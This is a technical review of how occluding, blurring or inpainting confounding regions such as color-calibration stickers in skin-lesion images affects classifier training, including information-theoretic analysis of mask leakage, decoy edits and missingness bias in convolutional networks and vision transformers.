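# Occluding, blurring or inpainting spurious image regions during training: the artifacts and their effects

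## How a known confounder is removed from training images

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures using a rule it learns from a large set of pictures that people have already labeled. In skin-cancer diagnosis, the picture is usually a dermoscopic photograph, a magnified close-up of a mole, and the label is benign or malignant. Some of these photographs also show a brightly colored oval sticker next to the mole. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, describe the stickers as color calibration charts. They found stickers in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images they took from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), and in none of the 2,506 malignant images.

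The sticker is a confounder, an image region that correlates with the label in the training data but has no bearing on the true answer. Training adjusts the classifier's weights only to reduce errors on the labeled pictures, and using the sticker reduces those errors because every picture with one is benign. A missing sticker is also informative, since 19.5% of the images without one are malignant, compared with 11.5% of the whole collection.

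A rule such as "sticker, therefore benign" is a shortcut, meaning a rule the model learns from a confounder or any other clue that will not hold in use. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that ordinary training does not stop a model from relying on such cues alone. The model can still score well on test images from the same source, but it fails when a clinician puts a sticker beside a melanoma. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) reproduced the problem on a small scale by adding a small gray square to a random corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The digit determined the square's shade in the training images, but the shade was random in the test images. Their small network, with two hidden layers, reached 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% on the test. On the same digits without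 squares, it had reached 98% in training and 96% on the test.

Nauta and colleagues used VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014, but newer networks can make the same error. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) trained two versions of four architectures, including ConvNeXt-S and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. One version was trained on skin images in which half of the benign moles had stickers, the other on images without stickers. They then gradually blended stickers into melanoma photographs that the models had classified correctly. In all four architectures, the output of the version trained with stickers changed at least eight times as much per step as that of the version trained without them.

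Accuracy is a poor measure of this failure because a program that called every image in the ISIC collection benign would be right 88.5% of the time. Medical studies therefore report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases called diseased, and specificity, the share of healthy cases called healthy. Both depend on the probability threshold for calling an image malignant, which Nauta and colleagues set at 0.4 to catch more cancers. The AUC (area under the curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The sticker shortcut raises specificity when benign images have stickers, but lowers sensitivity when malignant images have them too.

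### The edit and its mask

One remedy is to paint over the sticker in the training images and train the classifier again. The edit is a single formula:

x′ = (1 − r) · x + r · fill

The edited image is x′ = (1 − r) ⊙ x + r ⊙ fill, where x is the original image and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask r is a binary map the same size as the image, with a 1 at every pixel to be replaced by the fill and a 0 everywhere else. The label doesn't change, because removing a sticker from a photo of a benign mole doesn't make the mole any less benign. In *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, Chang, Adam and Goldenberg also make the reverse edit, in which they replace the object, keep the background, and train the model that the result is, for example, *not* a cat. Removing a confounder corresponds to their label-preserving edit.

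Making the mask is often the hard part. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) made masks for the ISIC stickers automatically. They used the SLIC algorithm to cut each image into segments of similar color and kept the segments whose average color was far from "typical caucasian skin tone", a criterion that would need rethinking for a more varied set of patients. Nauta and colleagues reused these masks and found that some left part of the sticker exposed. A program that fills a hole by continuing its surroundings may then use the leftover color to redraw the sticker, so they widened every mask by a few pixels. The wider masks also remove some skin that the classifier could have used.

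*DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) labels 20,211 dermoscopic images for stickers, rulers, ink, hair, dark corners and two kinds of gel trace. The labels record whether each is present but not where it is, so a mask still has to be made. (The paper calls these objects artifacts, as dermatology papers generally do, but the word is better kept for traces that the edit itself leaves in the image.) The mask can also come from the classifier's own attribution map, which shows how strongly each pixel influenced a prediction. *CAMEO* (2026) derives a lesion mask this way and repaints the skin around it. It first checks whether the map stays stable when the image is changed too slightly for a person to notice, because an unstable map may mark a shortcut instead of the lesion.

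### What replaces the masked pixels

The simplest fill is a single flat color. Chang and colleagues use gray, setting each masked pixel to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which becomes 0 when the software rescales the image to run from −1 to 1. Black is just as easy, and *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification* (2026) describes a white fill over everything outside the lesion. A constant fill removes all the original content under the mask but leaves a hard-edged blank in the mask's exact shape.

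Filling the masked region with noise gives it a texture. Chang and colleagues first draw random values that vary slowly across the region, then add finer Gaussian noise to each pixel and color channel separately, and clip the result to the permitted range. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, add noise to the original pixels inside the mask instead of replacing them. Weak noise therefore leaves the confounder visible, and they train the classifier to give the right label regardless.

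Blurring replaces each masked pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, which removes fine detail but keeps broad color. A blue sticker becomes a blue smudge unless the blur is wide enough to mix in much of the surrounding skin.

Shuffling rearranges the masked pixels at random, which preserves the proportion of each color but destroys the shapes. That makes sense for a background of trees or waves, where the shapes carry much of the information. It seems unlikely to help with a sticker, which stands out by its color.

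Tiling fills the masked region with a patch from the same image. Chang and colleagues find the largest rectangle that does not touch the masked region and repeat it until the region is full. The colors and textures are real, but seams and repetitions may show. In a variant for backgrounds, they take the tile from an image of a different class.

Inpainting estimates the missing content from the rest of the image. Classical algorithms need no training. Some extend colors and lines inward from the edge of the hole, as the Navier–Stokes method does, and others copy small pieces of matching texture. They fill in smooth skin easily, but over a large hole they tend to produce a smear or an unstructured texture. *InpDiffusion* (2025), a study of how to locate inpainted regions, distinguishes these traditional methods from inpainting by convolutional networks and by diffusion models.

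A generative adversarial network (GAN) used for inpainting consists of two networks trained together. One fills holes in images, and the other classifies images as filled or real. The first is trained to produce images that the second misclassifies as real. What it fills in depends on its training images. Chang and colleagues used a GAN pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, while Nauta and colleagues tuned their inpainting network only on skin images without stickers, so that it would produce only skin.

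Diffusion models, the newest of these tools, learn to reverse the gradual addition of noise. To fill a hole, such a model starts from pure noise in the masked area and removes it step by step, guided by the surrounding pixels. The result can look convincing but still contain something other than empty skin. *ControlFill* (2025) treats removal and creation as two separate tasks for the same inpainting model: continuing the background across the hole, or putting a new object there. Removing a sticker calls only for continuing the background, but a model without that instruction might paint in a second mole. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) makes the usual argument for generative fills, that masking, occluding and blurring tend to produce pictures unlike any in the dataset, whereas inpainted content stays plausible. However, a network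 may still detect a fill that looks plausible to people.

### Three choices that the formula leaves open

Studies that use the same mask and fill can still train quite different classifiers, partly because they treat the original images differently. Nauta and colleagues replaced the originals, so their retrained classifier had no stickers in its training data. This removes the incentive to use the sticker, but it also means that a sticker in the clinic is new to the classifier. Chang and colleagues kept the originals and added edited copies, with a separate term in the training loss for each. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) does the same and also penalizes any difference between the network's internal representations of the two versions. Adding copies keeps the sticker familiar and teaches the classifier to work without it. The copies do not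 by themselves teach the classifier to ignore a sticker, because it is still a perfect sign of a benign mole in the unedited half of the data.

In the ISIC collection, editing only the pictures with stickers would leave a filled region in 8,973 benign images and no malignant ones, so a fill would indicate a benign image just as the sticker did. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, describe the same problem with a classifier that detects tennis rackets by the people who hold them. If a researcher covers those people with gray boxes, every picture with a gray box contains a racket. The probability of a racket given a gray box is then 1.0, and they try to bring it down to 0.5. Decoy edits, which apply a fill where there was no confounder, can lower this probability. In ISIC, decoy edits on about 1,165 malignant images would make a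 fill equally common in both classes.

Researchers can leave the test images unedited or edit them too. Plumb and colleagues require natural images for measuring accuracy, because a model could otherwise score higher by exploiting traces of the edit. Unedited images can also be sorted by whether they contain the confounder. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports separate results for benign ISIC images with and without a sticker. Editing the test images, by removing stickers or pasting them beside melanomas, can isolate the sticker's effect on a given mole. However, an edited test set gives a sound estimate of clinical performance only if the clinic will edit its photographs in the same way, which requires a mask for every new patient.

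### The alternative that leaves the pixels intact

An explanation penalty leaves the image unchanged and uses the same mask in the training loss, penalizing the model when its prediction is attributed to the masked region. In the original version by Ross and colleagues, the loss has the usual term for wrong answers plus a multiple of Σ (r · g)². Here r is the mask, which is zero outside the marked region, and g is the gradient, the amount by which the model's log-probabilities would shift if a given pixel changed slightly. Rieger and colleagues replaced the gradient with a score for how much a whole region contributes to the output, and pushed that score toward zero for the stickers. Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty to deletion because human masks are often imprecise, and a penalty leaves the evidence under a badly drawn mask in the picture. Not every image needs a mask. *Regularizing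 Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports an experiment on the ISIC stickers with masks for only 292 training images, 1.5% of the total. The method depends on accurate attribution, however, and Heo and colleagues argue that a small gradient at the training images guarantees little about what happens when the region changes a lot.

### What can go wrong, and how to find out

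Painting over the region can fail in three ways. First, the filled region can be out-of-distribution, meaning that inputs like it are absent or very rare in the model's training data or in later use. The model may then err because of the blank itself (missingness bias). Second, the mask's presence, position, size or shape can carry information about the label (mask leakage), and the model can learn a new shortcut from it. Third, the mask can cover part of the mole or other valid diagnostic evidence along with the confounder.

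Theory can show, under stated assumptions, whether a filled image still contains information about the label, but it cannot predict whether a given network will use that information. Blanking out regions of pictures and passing them to a trained classifier directly tests how it responds to unfamiliar input. The results reveal much less about a classifier trained on filled images. To learn how the edit changes the rule a network learns, researchers have to train the same network several times, varying only the fill or only the choice of images, and the result holds only for that network and dataset. Detection studies train a separate program to find inpainted regions. If it succeeds, the inpainting has left a trace that a classifier could use, but this does not prove that one does. Medical-image studies either hide the diagnostic region, to see how much of the label a model can recover from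 the rest of the image, or remove real stickers, rulers and ink. These studies come closest to clinical use, but the three failures can occur together in them, and a drop in sensitivity alone does not identify which of them caused it.

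## Theory: when a filled region still gives the label away

Information theory measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another, so it can show how much of the label remains readable in a picture after an edit. The calculation starts with the entropy of the label, written H(C), which is the uncertainty about the diagnosis before anyone looks at the picture. Two equally common classes give 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the ISIC collection, where 11.5% of the images are malignant, the uncertainty is smaller:

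H(C) = −0.115 · log₂ 0.115 − 0.885 · log₂ 0.885 ≈ 0.515 bits

The mutual information I(X;C) = H(C) − H(C|X) is the average drop in this uncertainty from learning X, where H(C|X) is the uncertainty that remains. It is zero exactly when X and C are independent. A conditional version, I(X;C|M), measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about C when M is already known. These quantities are upper limits on what any classifier could extract, and a real network may extract less.

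### Separating the mask from the pixels

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) applied this measure to edited images. The paper studied a common test of attribution maps, in which the tester deletes the pixels that a map ranks as most important in each image, fills the holes, retrains a classifier on the edited images, and checks how far its accuracy falls. A good map should cause a steep fall, but accuracy might stay high because the new classifier learns from the holes. A painted-over sticker raises the same problem.

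Let M be the mask (the r of the edit formula, now a random quantity that differs from image to image) and x′ the edited image. The chain rule for mutual information splits the information in a pair into what the first member provides and what the second adds. Applying it to x′ and M in both orders gives

I(C; x′, M) = I(C;M) + I(C;x′|M)

I(C; x′, M) = I(C;x′) + I(C;M|x′)

The left sides are the same, so the right sides must be equal, and rearranging them gives the identity of Rong and colleagues:

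I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

The left side is all the label information in the edited image. On the right, I(C;x′|M) is the feature information, which is what the pixel values add once the mask is known. I(C;M) is the mask information, which is how much can be inferred about the label from the black-and-white mask alone. The last term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask adds once the edited image is known. If the image holds no trace of where the edit was, the mask still adds information, and the mitigator can cancel the mask information.

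This cancellation does not occur if the fill is a shade of gray found nowhere else in the dataset. Anyone can then recover the mask by listing the gray pixels, so H(M|x′) = 0. The mitigator lies between 0 and H(M|x′), so it is also zero, and all of the mask information remains in the image. Rong and colleagues call such a fill invertible. Real photographs contain a few pixels of almost any gray, but a solid block with sharp edges is still easy to recognize.

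In their example, a classifier must say whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A sensible attribution map marks the object, so the tester deletes the object. The retrained classifier uses the position of the hole to answer correctly every time. Because accuracy does not fall, the test gives a good map a bad score.

The identity needs care because the mitigator is also zero when the rest of the picture already settles the diagnosis. If every melanoma were unmistakable, the mask would add no information about the diagnosis beyond the picture, even with a flawless fill. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) avoids this ambiguity by defining encoding through conditional dependence. A selection of inputs "encodes" the label if the label still depends on which inputs were selected once their values are known.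 For a painted-over sticker, the test is whether the mask's outline improves on a diagnosis from the visible skin. Even if it does not, a network may rely on the outline because it is easier to learn.

### How much a mask can carry

To measure the mask information on real pictures, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, only on masks from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The network reached almost 80% accuracy without any pixel values, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images and 10% for guessing.

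These masks came from a trained classifier's attribution maps. Such a map depends on the whole image and on what the classifier computed from it, and it often follows the object's outline. A sticker's outline has no such connection to the mole beside it. The 80% is therefore a poor estimate for sticker masks, but it is a serious concern when masks come from a model's own attribution maps, as in *CAMEO*.

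In the same study, accuracy sometimes depended little on how many pixels were deleted. For one attribution method, a network retrained on constant-filled images scored 74.9% with the top-ranked 10% of pixels deleted and 73.7% with 70% deleted. With a fill designed to hide the mask, the scores were 69.7% and 66.5%. Redundancy between neighboring pixels partly explains why accuracy fell so little, but the gap between the two fills suggests that the constant fill also revealed the class.

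*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) had already reported a more extreme case in L2X, a method in which one network selects pixels and a second classifies the image from the selection. With a single pixel selected per image of a handwritten digit, the pair reached 96.0% accuracy. The pixel's position can identify the digit, which its brightness alone cannot, if the first network selects one spot for every 3 and another for every 7. The 784 positions in a 28 × 28 image can carry up to 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten equally common digits takes only 3.3. Jethani and colleagues proved that one selected pixel is enough to encode the label whenever the image determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes.

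Nobody trains a sticker mask to send a message, of course. The result matters here because it shows that a mask's capacity has little to do with its area. Jethani and colleagues proposed an evaluator, EVAL-X, which trains on masks that hide each pixel with probability 0.5, regardless of the image. Masks of this kind are independent of the label, so a classifier has nothing to learn from them. (As a way of ranking explanations the remedy is incomplete: Puli and colleagues proved that neither EVAL-X nor the older remove-and-retrain test reliably scores explanations without encoding above those with it.)

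### The gray stickers in bits

The counts that Nauta and colleagues give for the ISIC images are enough to calculate the leak from a gray fill. After a researcher grays out every sticker, 8,973 of the 21,804 images contain a gray shape. All of them are benign, so no uncertainty about them remains. The other 12,831 images include all 2,506 malignant ones, or 19.5%, which leaves 0.712 bits of uncertainty. Weighting each group by its share of the collection gives

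H(C | gray) = 0.412 · 0 + 0.588 · 0.712 ≈ 0.419 bits

I(C; gray) = H(C) − H(C | gray) ≈ 0.095 bits

That is almost a fifth of the label's 0.515 bits. The gray shapes are in the same images as the original stickers were, so their presence carries the same 0.095 bits, and the edit has removed none of that information.

This would show up in the AUC but not in accuracy. A classifier that used only the gray shape would rank images without one as more suspicious. A malignant image would then rank above the 46.5% of benign images that have the shape and tie with the rest, giving an AUC of 0.465 + 0.535/2 ≈ 0.73. The same classifier would get its highest accuracy by calling every image benign, because most images without the shape are benign too.

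The leak grows if the researcher samples both classes equally often during training, a common way of handling rare diseases. The label then has 1 bit of entropy, and the gray shape provides I = 0.284 bits of information about it. For two equally common classes, Rong and colleagues give limits on the accuracy of the best classifier. The lower limit is (1 + I)/2. The upper limit is the value of a between 0.5 and 1 for which a coin that lands heads with probability a has entropy 1 − I. Here the limits are 64% and 80%. The rule "gray means benign, otherwise malignant" is right 73% of the time without using any pixels of the mole.

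### Decoy edits as a balance condition

Decoy edits stop presence from carrying information if n, the number of malignant images that receive one, satisfies

n / 2,506 = 8,973 / 19,298

so n ≈ 1,165. About 46.5% of each class then contains a gray shape, and I(C; gray) is zero apart from rounding. The balancing rule of Plumb and colleagues rests on the same principle. More decoys are not safer: graying a region in all 2,506 malignant images would raise the leak to 0.116 bits, worse than using no decoys, because an image without a gray shape would then be certain to be benign.

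Balancing presence does not balance the rest of the mask. By the chain rule again,

I(C;M) = I(C; presence) + I(C; place, size, shape | presence)

and decoys in the right number bring only the first term to zero. Suppose someone put every decoy in the middle of the picture, while the real masks were all near the edge. Position would then settle the diagnosis for the 46.5% of images with a gray shape, and the mask would carry 0.465 · 0.515 ≈ 0.24 bits. Careless decoys can therefore leak more than twice as much as the gray stickers did on their own.

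A subtler version of this could easily happen in practice. When Nauta and colleagues pasted stickers from benign images into 492 malignant test images, some stickers covered part of the mole, so they removed those images by hand and kept 361. If decoys overlapped the mole as often (27% of the time) and the real masks never did, a gray shape touching a mole would be a sure sign of malignancy. The overlap alone would leave about 0.047 bits of information about the label in the mask, half of the original leak. The overlapping decoys would also cover diagnostic tissue, and only in malignant images.

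Giving decoy masks the size, shape and position of real ones reduces the label leak but does not eliminate it. If malignant moles tend to be larger, a decoy in a copied position will overlap them more often. Moving the decoy to avoid the mole makes its position depend on the mole's size, which is a clue to the diagnosis. Researchers can test for a remaining leak by training a classifier on the masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did. An AUC near 0.5 would be reassuring, though a stronger classifier might still find a signal.

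### Fills that hide the mask

The other approach is to accept that the mask may contain label information and keep it out of the edited image. Rong and colleagues call a fill minimally revealing if two conditions hold: x′ and M are independent within each class, so that I(x′;M|C) = 0, and they share almost no information overall, so that I(x′;M) ≈ 0. The reason for these conditions is the equality

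I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′) = I(x′;M) − I(x′;M|C)

whose left side is the mask's net contribution in the earlier identity. If both terms on the right are near zero, the mitigator cancels the mask information. Rong and colleagues note that an exact zero is impossible in general, because a picture and a mask that both depend on the diagnosis must share some information about it. In the ISIC data, for instance, an obvious melanoma reveals that nobody removed a sticker from that image, however good the fills are elsewhere.

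Their own fill, Noisy Linear Imputation, sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbor and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbors are missing too, the averages form a system of equations that a computer can solve quickly. The method then adds a little random noise, since a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that exactly equal the average of their neighbors. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by deleting the most important pixels first and once by deleting the least important first. The two rankings were unrelated with a constant fill (a rank correlation of −0.01), but with the noisy fill the correlation was 0.61. A fill from a generative adversarial network hid the mask even better, though it added new patterns to a dog in the image.

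A theorem about tables with missing values, such as patient records, gives a deeper reason for the noise. In *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?*, Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) proved that if an algorithm fills each gap from the values that are present, then for almost every smooth, deterministic fill, the missing entries can almost surely be identified from the completed data. Suppose a picture has only two pixels. Complete pictures can fall anywhere in a square, with one pixel's brightness on each axis. If the fill always calculates the second pixel from the first, every filled picture falls on a single curve. A complete picture has zero probability of landing exactly on that curve, so any picture on it has almost certainly been filled. With more pixels the curve becomes a surface, and different masks give different surfaces, which for typical fills cross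 only in negligible places.

Le Morvan and colleagues regard this as good news. A gap in a patient's record can be legitimate evidence, and they conclude that a powerful learner with unlimited data can reach the best possible predictions after almost any fill, even a crude one. For a painted-over sticker, the same theorem describes a leak. However, the theorem assumes continuous values, whereas ordinary image files round each color to one of 256 levels, and the rule that recovers the mask may be so irregular that learning it would take a huge number of images. The theorem therefore rules out the argument that a good enough best guess must be untraceable, but it doesn't show that a network will find the trace of a smooth fill. It doesn't apply to random noise, which spreads the filled pictures over the whole square again, or to an inpainter that draws a new sample each time.

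### What filling with the mean preserves

Many studies use the dataset's average color as their constant fill. Singh and Lee (2017) derived a justification for this in *Hide-and-Seek*. They hid random squares in the training images so that the networks would learn to use more than an object's most distinctive part, and they tested on complete images. They wanted the first layer's outputs to be similar in training and testing.

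That layer consists of small filters. A filter multiplies each pixel xᵢ in a little window by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, giving Σ wᵢ · xᵢ. In an edited image, the window can lie entirely on visible pixels, entirely on pixels filled with some value v, or across the border. In a complete image only the first case occurs. Let μ be the mean pixel value of the dataset. If every position has this mean, the expected output on visible pixels is

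E[Σ wᵢ · xᵢ] = Σ wᵢ · E[xᵢ] = Σ wᵢ · μ

With v = μ, a window inside the fill also gives Σ wᵢ · μ. A window that crosses the border gives the same total on average, because each visible pixel contributes its weight times μ on average and each filled pixel contributes exactly that amount. No other constant keeps these totals equal for every possible filter. Singh and Lee found this choice crucial for similar behavior in training and testing.

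The derivation covers only the average output of a linear filter. Consider a filter that subtracts one pixel's brightness from its neighbor's, as an edge detector does. Suppose that brightness has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that neighboring pixels have a correlation of 0.9, close to the 0.89 that Rong and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. On untouched pixels, the output has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 · 0.04 · (1 − 0.9) = 0.008. Inside the fill, the output is always 0. Across the border, only one of the two pixels varies, so the variance is 0.04, five times the normal value. The mean is 0 in all three places, but the filled region is unnaturally flat and has an unnaturally strong edge.

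The next step in most networks replaces every negative output with zero. If the filter's outputs follow a bell curve, their averages after this step are about 0.036 on untouched pixels, 0 inside the fill and 0.080 across the border, so they no longer match. Le Morvan and colleagues prove more generally that, for smooth functions, the gap between a function's average and its value at the average input is at most half the function's curvature times the variance of the missing values. Filling with the mean is therefore safe only where the function is nearly straight or the missing pixels hardly vary.

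Singh, Yu and colleagues (2018) returned to the border problem in a longer paper, also called *Hide-and-Seek*. They argued that few filter windows cross a border and that the artificial edges "will not be informative" for the task, and they saw no noticeable artifacts in a network's learned filters. The argument is sound for their masks, which were independent of the label. They hid each square with probability 0.5, whatever the image showed, and chose new squares on every pass through the data. But graying out stickers in benign images creates an edge that is informative, so training favors a filter that detects it.

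They also tried dropping half of the individual pixels at random during training. The standard form of this technique, called dropout, rescales outputs to keep their expected value the same, but this was evidently not enough to preserve accuracy. The share of test images in which the network both named and located the object correctly fell from 36.25% to 7.65%, and recovered to 31.68% when they also dropped pixels at test time.

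### Lost evidence

A mask can also cover something the classifier needs. Let h be the hidden part of the original image and v the visible part. The lost evidence is the label information in h that v lacks:

L = I(C; h | v, M)

A fill normally takes only v and M as its input, perhaps with some random numbers. Processing cannot create information about the label, so

I(C;x′) ≤ I(C; v, M) = I(C; x, M) − L

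and no fill can recover L, however realistic it looks. A fill that draws on something else, such as a tile from an image of another class or a text prompt that mentions the diagnosis, can exceed this limit. What it adds is a clue that the original picture did not contain.

The value of L depends on the data used to calculate it. In the ISIC training set without decoys, every masked image is benign. A mask therefore reveals the label, so h adds nothing and L is zero, even if the masks cover half of each mole. To get a meaningful value, a researcher has to put the same masks on sticker-free images from both classes and measure how much the hidden pixels would have helped. Under these conditions, a mask that covers only the sticker loses no information, because the photograph never recorded the skin underneath, but a wider mask may lose some.

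L depends more on redundancy than on area. If both halves of a mole's border are equally irregular, hiding one half loses little information. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes a technique that deletes over 97% of the pixels in each training image, yet the resulting models come within a few points of the test accuracy of models trained on complete images. The technique uses the lasso, a statistical method that keeps a small set of useful predictors, so an ordinary mask that hid as many pixels would probably reduce accuracy more. But even a small mask can lose a lot of information if it covers the only visible sign of a melanoma.

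*OASIC* (Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt, 2026) makes a similar distinction for partly hidden objects, attributing errors to lost visual information and to distracting patterns on whatever is in front. The system masks the obstruction in gray at test time, estimates how much of the object is hidden, and picks a model trained with about that much masking. Compared with standard training on obstructed images, this raised the paper's measure of performance under occlusion by 18.5 points. The gray mask removes the distracting patterns, and the choice of model helps the system use the remaining pixels, but neither can recover the hidden part of the object.

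### What a perfect inpainter would solve

An ideal inpainter would fill the hidden part of an image by sampling from the ways real, sticker-free photographs continue the visible part, in proportion to how often each occurs. Its fills would have no flat patches, artificial edges or identifiable texture, so the filled images would not be unfamiliar input, and the fill itself would leave no trace of the mask. The absence of a sticker would also stop being a sign of malignancy, because no image would contain one.

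The hidden evidence would still be lost, and its loss would also distort the training labels. The inpainter does not receive the diagnosis as input. If the hidden pixels would have added nothing to the diagnosis (L = 0), a fill drawn this way suits benign and malignant images equally well. But if the mask covers part of the mole, the inpainter will sometimes continue it with malignant-looking tissue in an image labelled benign. Nauta and colleagues trained their inpainter on sticker-free images, which include all the malignant ones, so it had such tissue to learn from. The classifier would learn from the filled images that malignant features are weaker evidence than they really are. An inpainter that always painted the average of the possible continuations would soften those features, but its fill would be smooth and deterministic, the kind that Le Morvan and colleagues proved to be traceable.

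Perfect inpainting would also leave everything outside the mask unchanged. If the clinics that used stickers also had a different camera or different patients, the lighting, the color balance or the skin itself could still separate their benign images from the rest. In the identity of Rong and colleagues, these differences would count as feature information, just as the color and border of the mole do.

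## Tests on trained classifiers: blanked regions as unfamiliar input

A fill that carries no information about the label can still cause errors, because few classifiers are trained on images with blanked regions. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in networks trained on ImageNet and named it missingness bias. The paper studied explanation tools, which delete parts of an image to find out what a prediction depends on, but covering a sticker with a gray patch gives a network much the same kind of input.

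Jain and colleagues compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 26 million parameters, and ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. Both had been trained on ImageNet with the same simple augmentations, random crops and horizontal flips. The test used 10,000 validation images, each divided into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. The researchers removed squares in random order, most salient first, or least salient first, using a ResNet-50 saliency map to rank them for both networks. They painted the removed squares black for the ResNet and left them out of the transformer's input.

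When half the squares were blacked out at random, the ResNet's predictions shifted from an even spread over the classes toward a few unrelated ones, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Class entropy, computed from the network's predictions rather than the true labels, measures this skew and falls toward zero as one class takes over. The ResNet's class entropy dropped severely as more squares were blacked out, while the transformer's stayed high. In one example, the ResNet classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were missing. The transformer predicted "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once. The ResNet seems to have classified the mask, since a photograph full of black squares looks something like a crossword.

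Blacking out the least salient squares, which mostly lie in the background, is a more informative test than hiding the object, which should change the prediction. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly there too. Salience is only a rough guide to relevance, and a background can hold real evidence, but the transformer mostly kept its predictions with the same squares blacked out. To check whether the new predictions were sensible, Jain and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to score how close each one was to the original. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were largely irrelevant to the picture, while the transformer's remained related.

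### Why a convolution has to process the fill

A convolutional filter computes a weighted sum that needs a number at every pixel in its window, and no number marks a pixel as missing. After the usual rescaling, zero stands for a color, such as the ImageNet mean in *Growing to See* (2026). Filters respond to the flat patch and its edges. After one layer of 3 × 3 filters, outputs one pixel outside the patch also depend on the fill, and each further layer extends this distance.

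A vision transformer first cuts the image into squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that describes the square's content and position. Its self-attention layers then update each token with a weighted average over all the tokens:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Here vⱼ is the content that token j contributes, and sᵢⱼ is a score for its relevance to token i. Both sums run over the tokens that are present. If a token is missing, its term disappears from both sums, the remaining weights still add up to 1, and the network needs no substitute for the token. Jain and colleagues drop tokens after the network has added the position codes, so the remaining squares keep the codes for their original positions.

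In token dropping, Jain and colleagues drop a whole square even when the mask covers only part of it, which around a sticker would remove some extra skin. Dropping tokens does hide the fill's color, but the missing squares can be identified exactly from the position codes of the remaining tokens. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) is therefore only partly right that the method would make a transformer completely insensitive to the fill's color and the mask's shape. An ordinary transformer has had no reason to learn from the gaps, since its training images had none. But if someone dropped the sticker tokens from benign training images and kept every token in the malignant ones, the gaps would be as good a clue as a gray patch.

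### Other fills, shapes and networks

Jain and colleagues repeated the test with the dataset's mean color, one random color per image, and a random color for every pixel (noise), and the results closely matched those for black. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels reduced the bias but did not remove it. They could still roughly tell the class of a fully blurred image, so part of the improvement may come from content that the blur failed to hide.

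The effect also appeared in ResNet-18, Inception-v3, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations. It persisted with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide, though it was weaker for the largest, and when irregular segments from the SLIC algorithm replaced the square patches. When Jain and colleagues blacked out pixels for the transformer as well, it did worse than with dropped tokens but much better than the ResNet, so some of its advantage does not come from dropping tokens.

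One of their experiments comes closer to removing a confounder. They trained both networks to list the objects in everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, then removed the people from 21,634 images and left the other labeled objects uncovered. The ResNet's list of those other objects changed more than the transformer's. Some change is legitimate in both networks, because removing a person also removes evidence for objects such as a tennis racket.

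Missingness bias can also affect which regions researchers choose to mask. LIME, a common explanation method, scores the regions of an image by blanking them out in many combinations. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colors and compared the regions it ranked highest. For the ResNet, the rankings from different colors agreed little better than random ones. If a researcher uses such a map to decide what to paint over, the fill color used to make the map may determine which region they pick.

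Most of the recent evidence indicates that transformers handle blanked regions better than convolutional networks do. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) shows eight ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 classifies correctly when whole but wrongly when partly masked. For example, it labels a masked brambling as a crossword puzzle and a masked panda as a soccer ball. Vision transformers classify all eight correctly when the masked tokens are dropped. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often the effect occurs. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) compares convolutional and transformer versions of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. The two types were about equally accurate on fully visible vehicles, but the transformers were more robust to occlusion.

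*Staying VIGILant* (2026) makes the same comparison in a multimodal language model, which answers questions about pictures. Its method needs a version of the input where the model cannot use the image. Blocking attention from the text to the image tokens scored 86.9 on a test of whether the model reports objects that are not there. Shuffling the image scored 85.9, blurring it 85.6 and blacking it out 84.7. The differences are small, but removing the image without a fill again did best.

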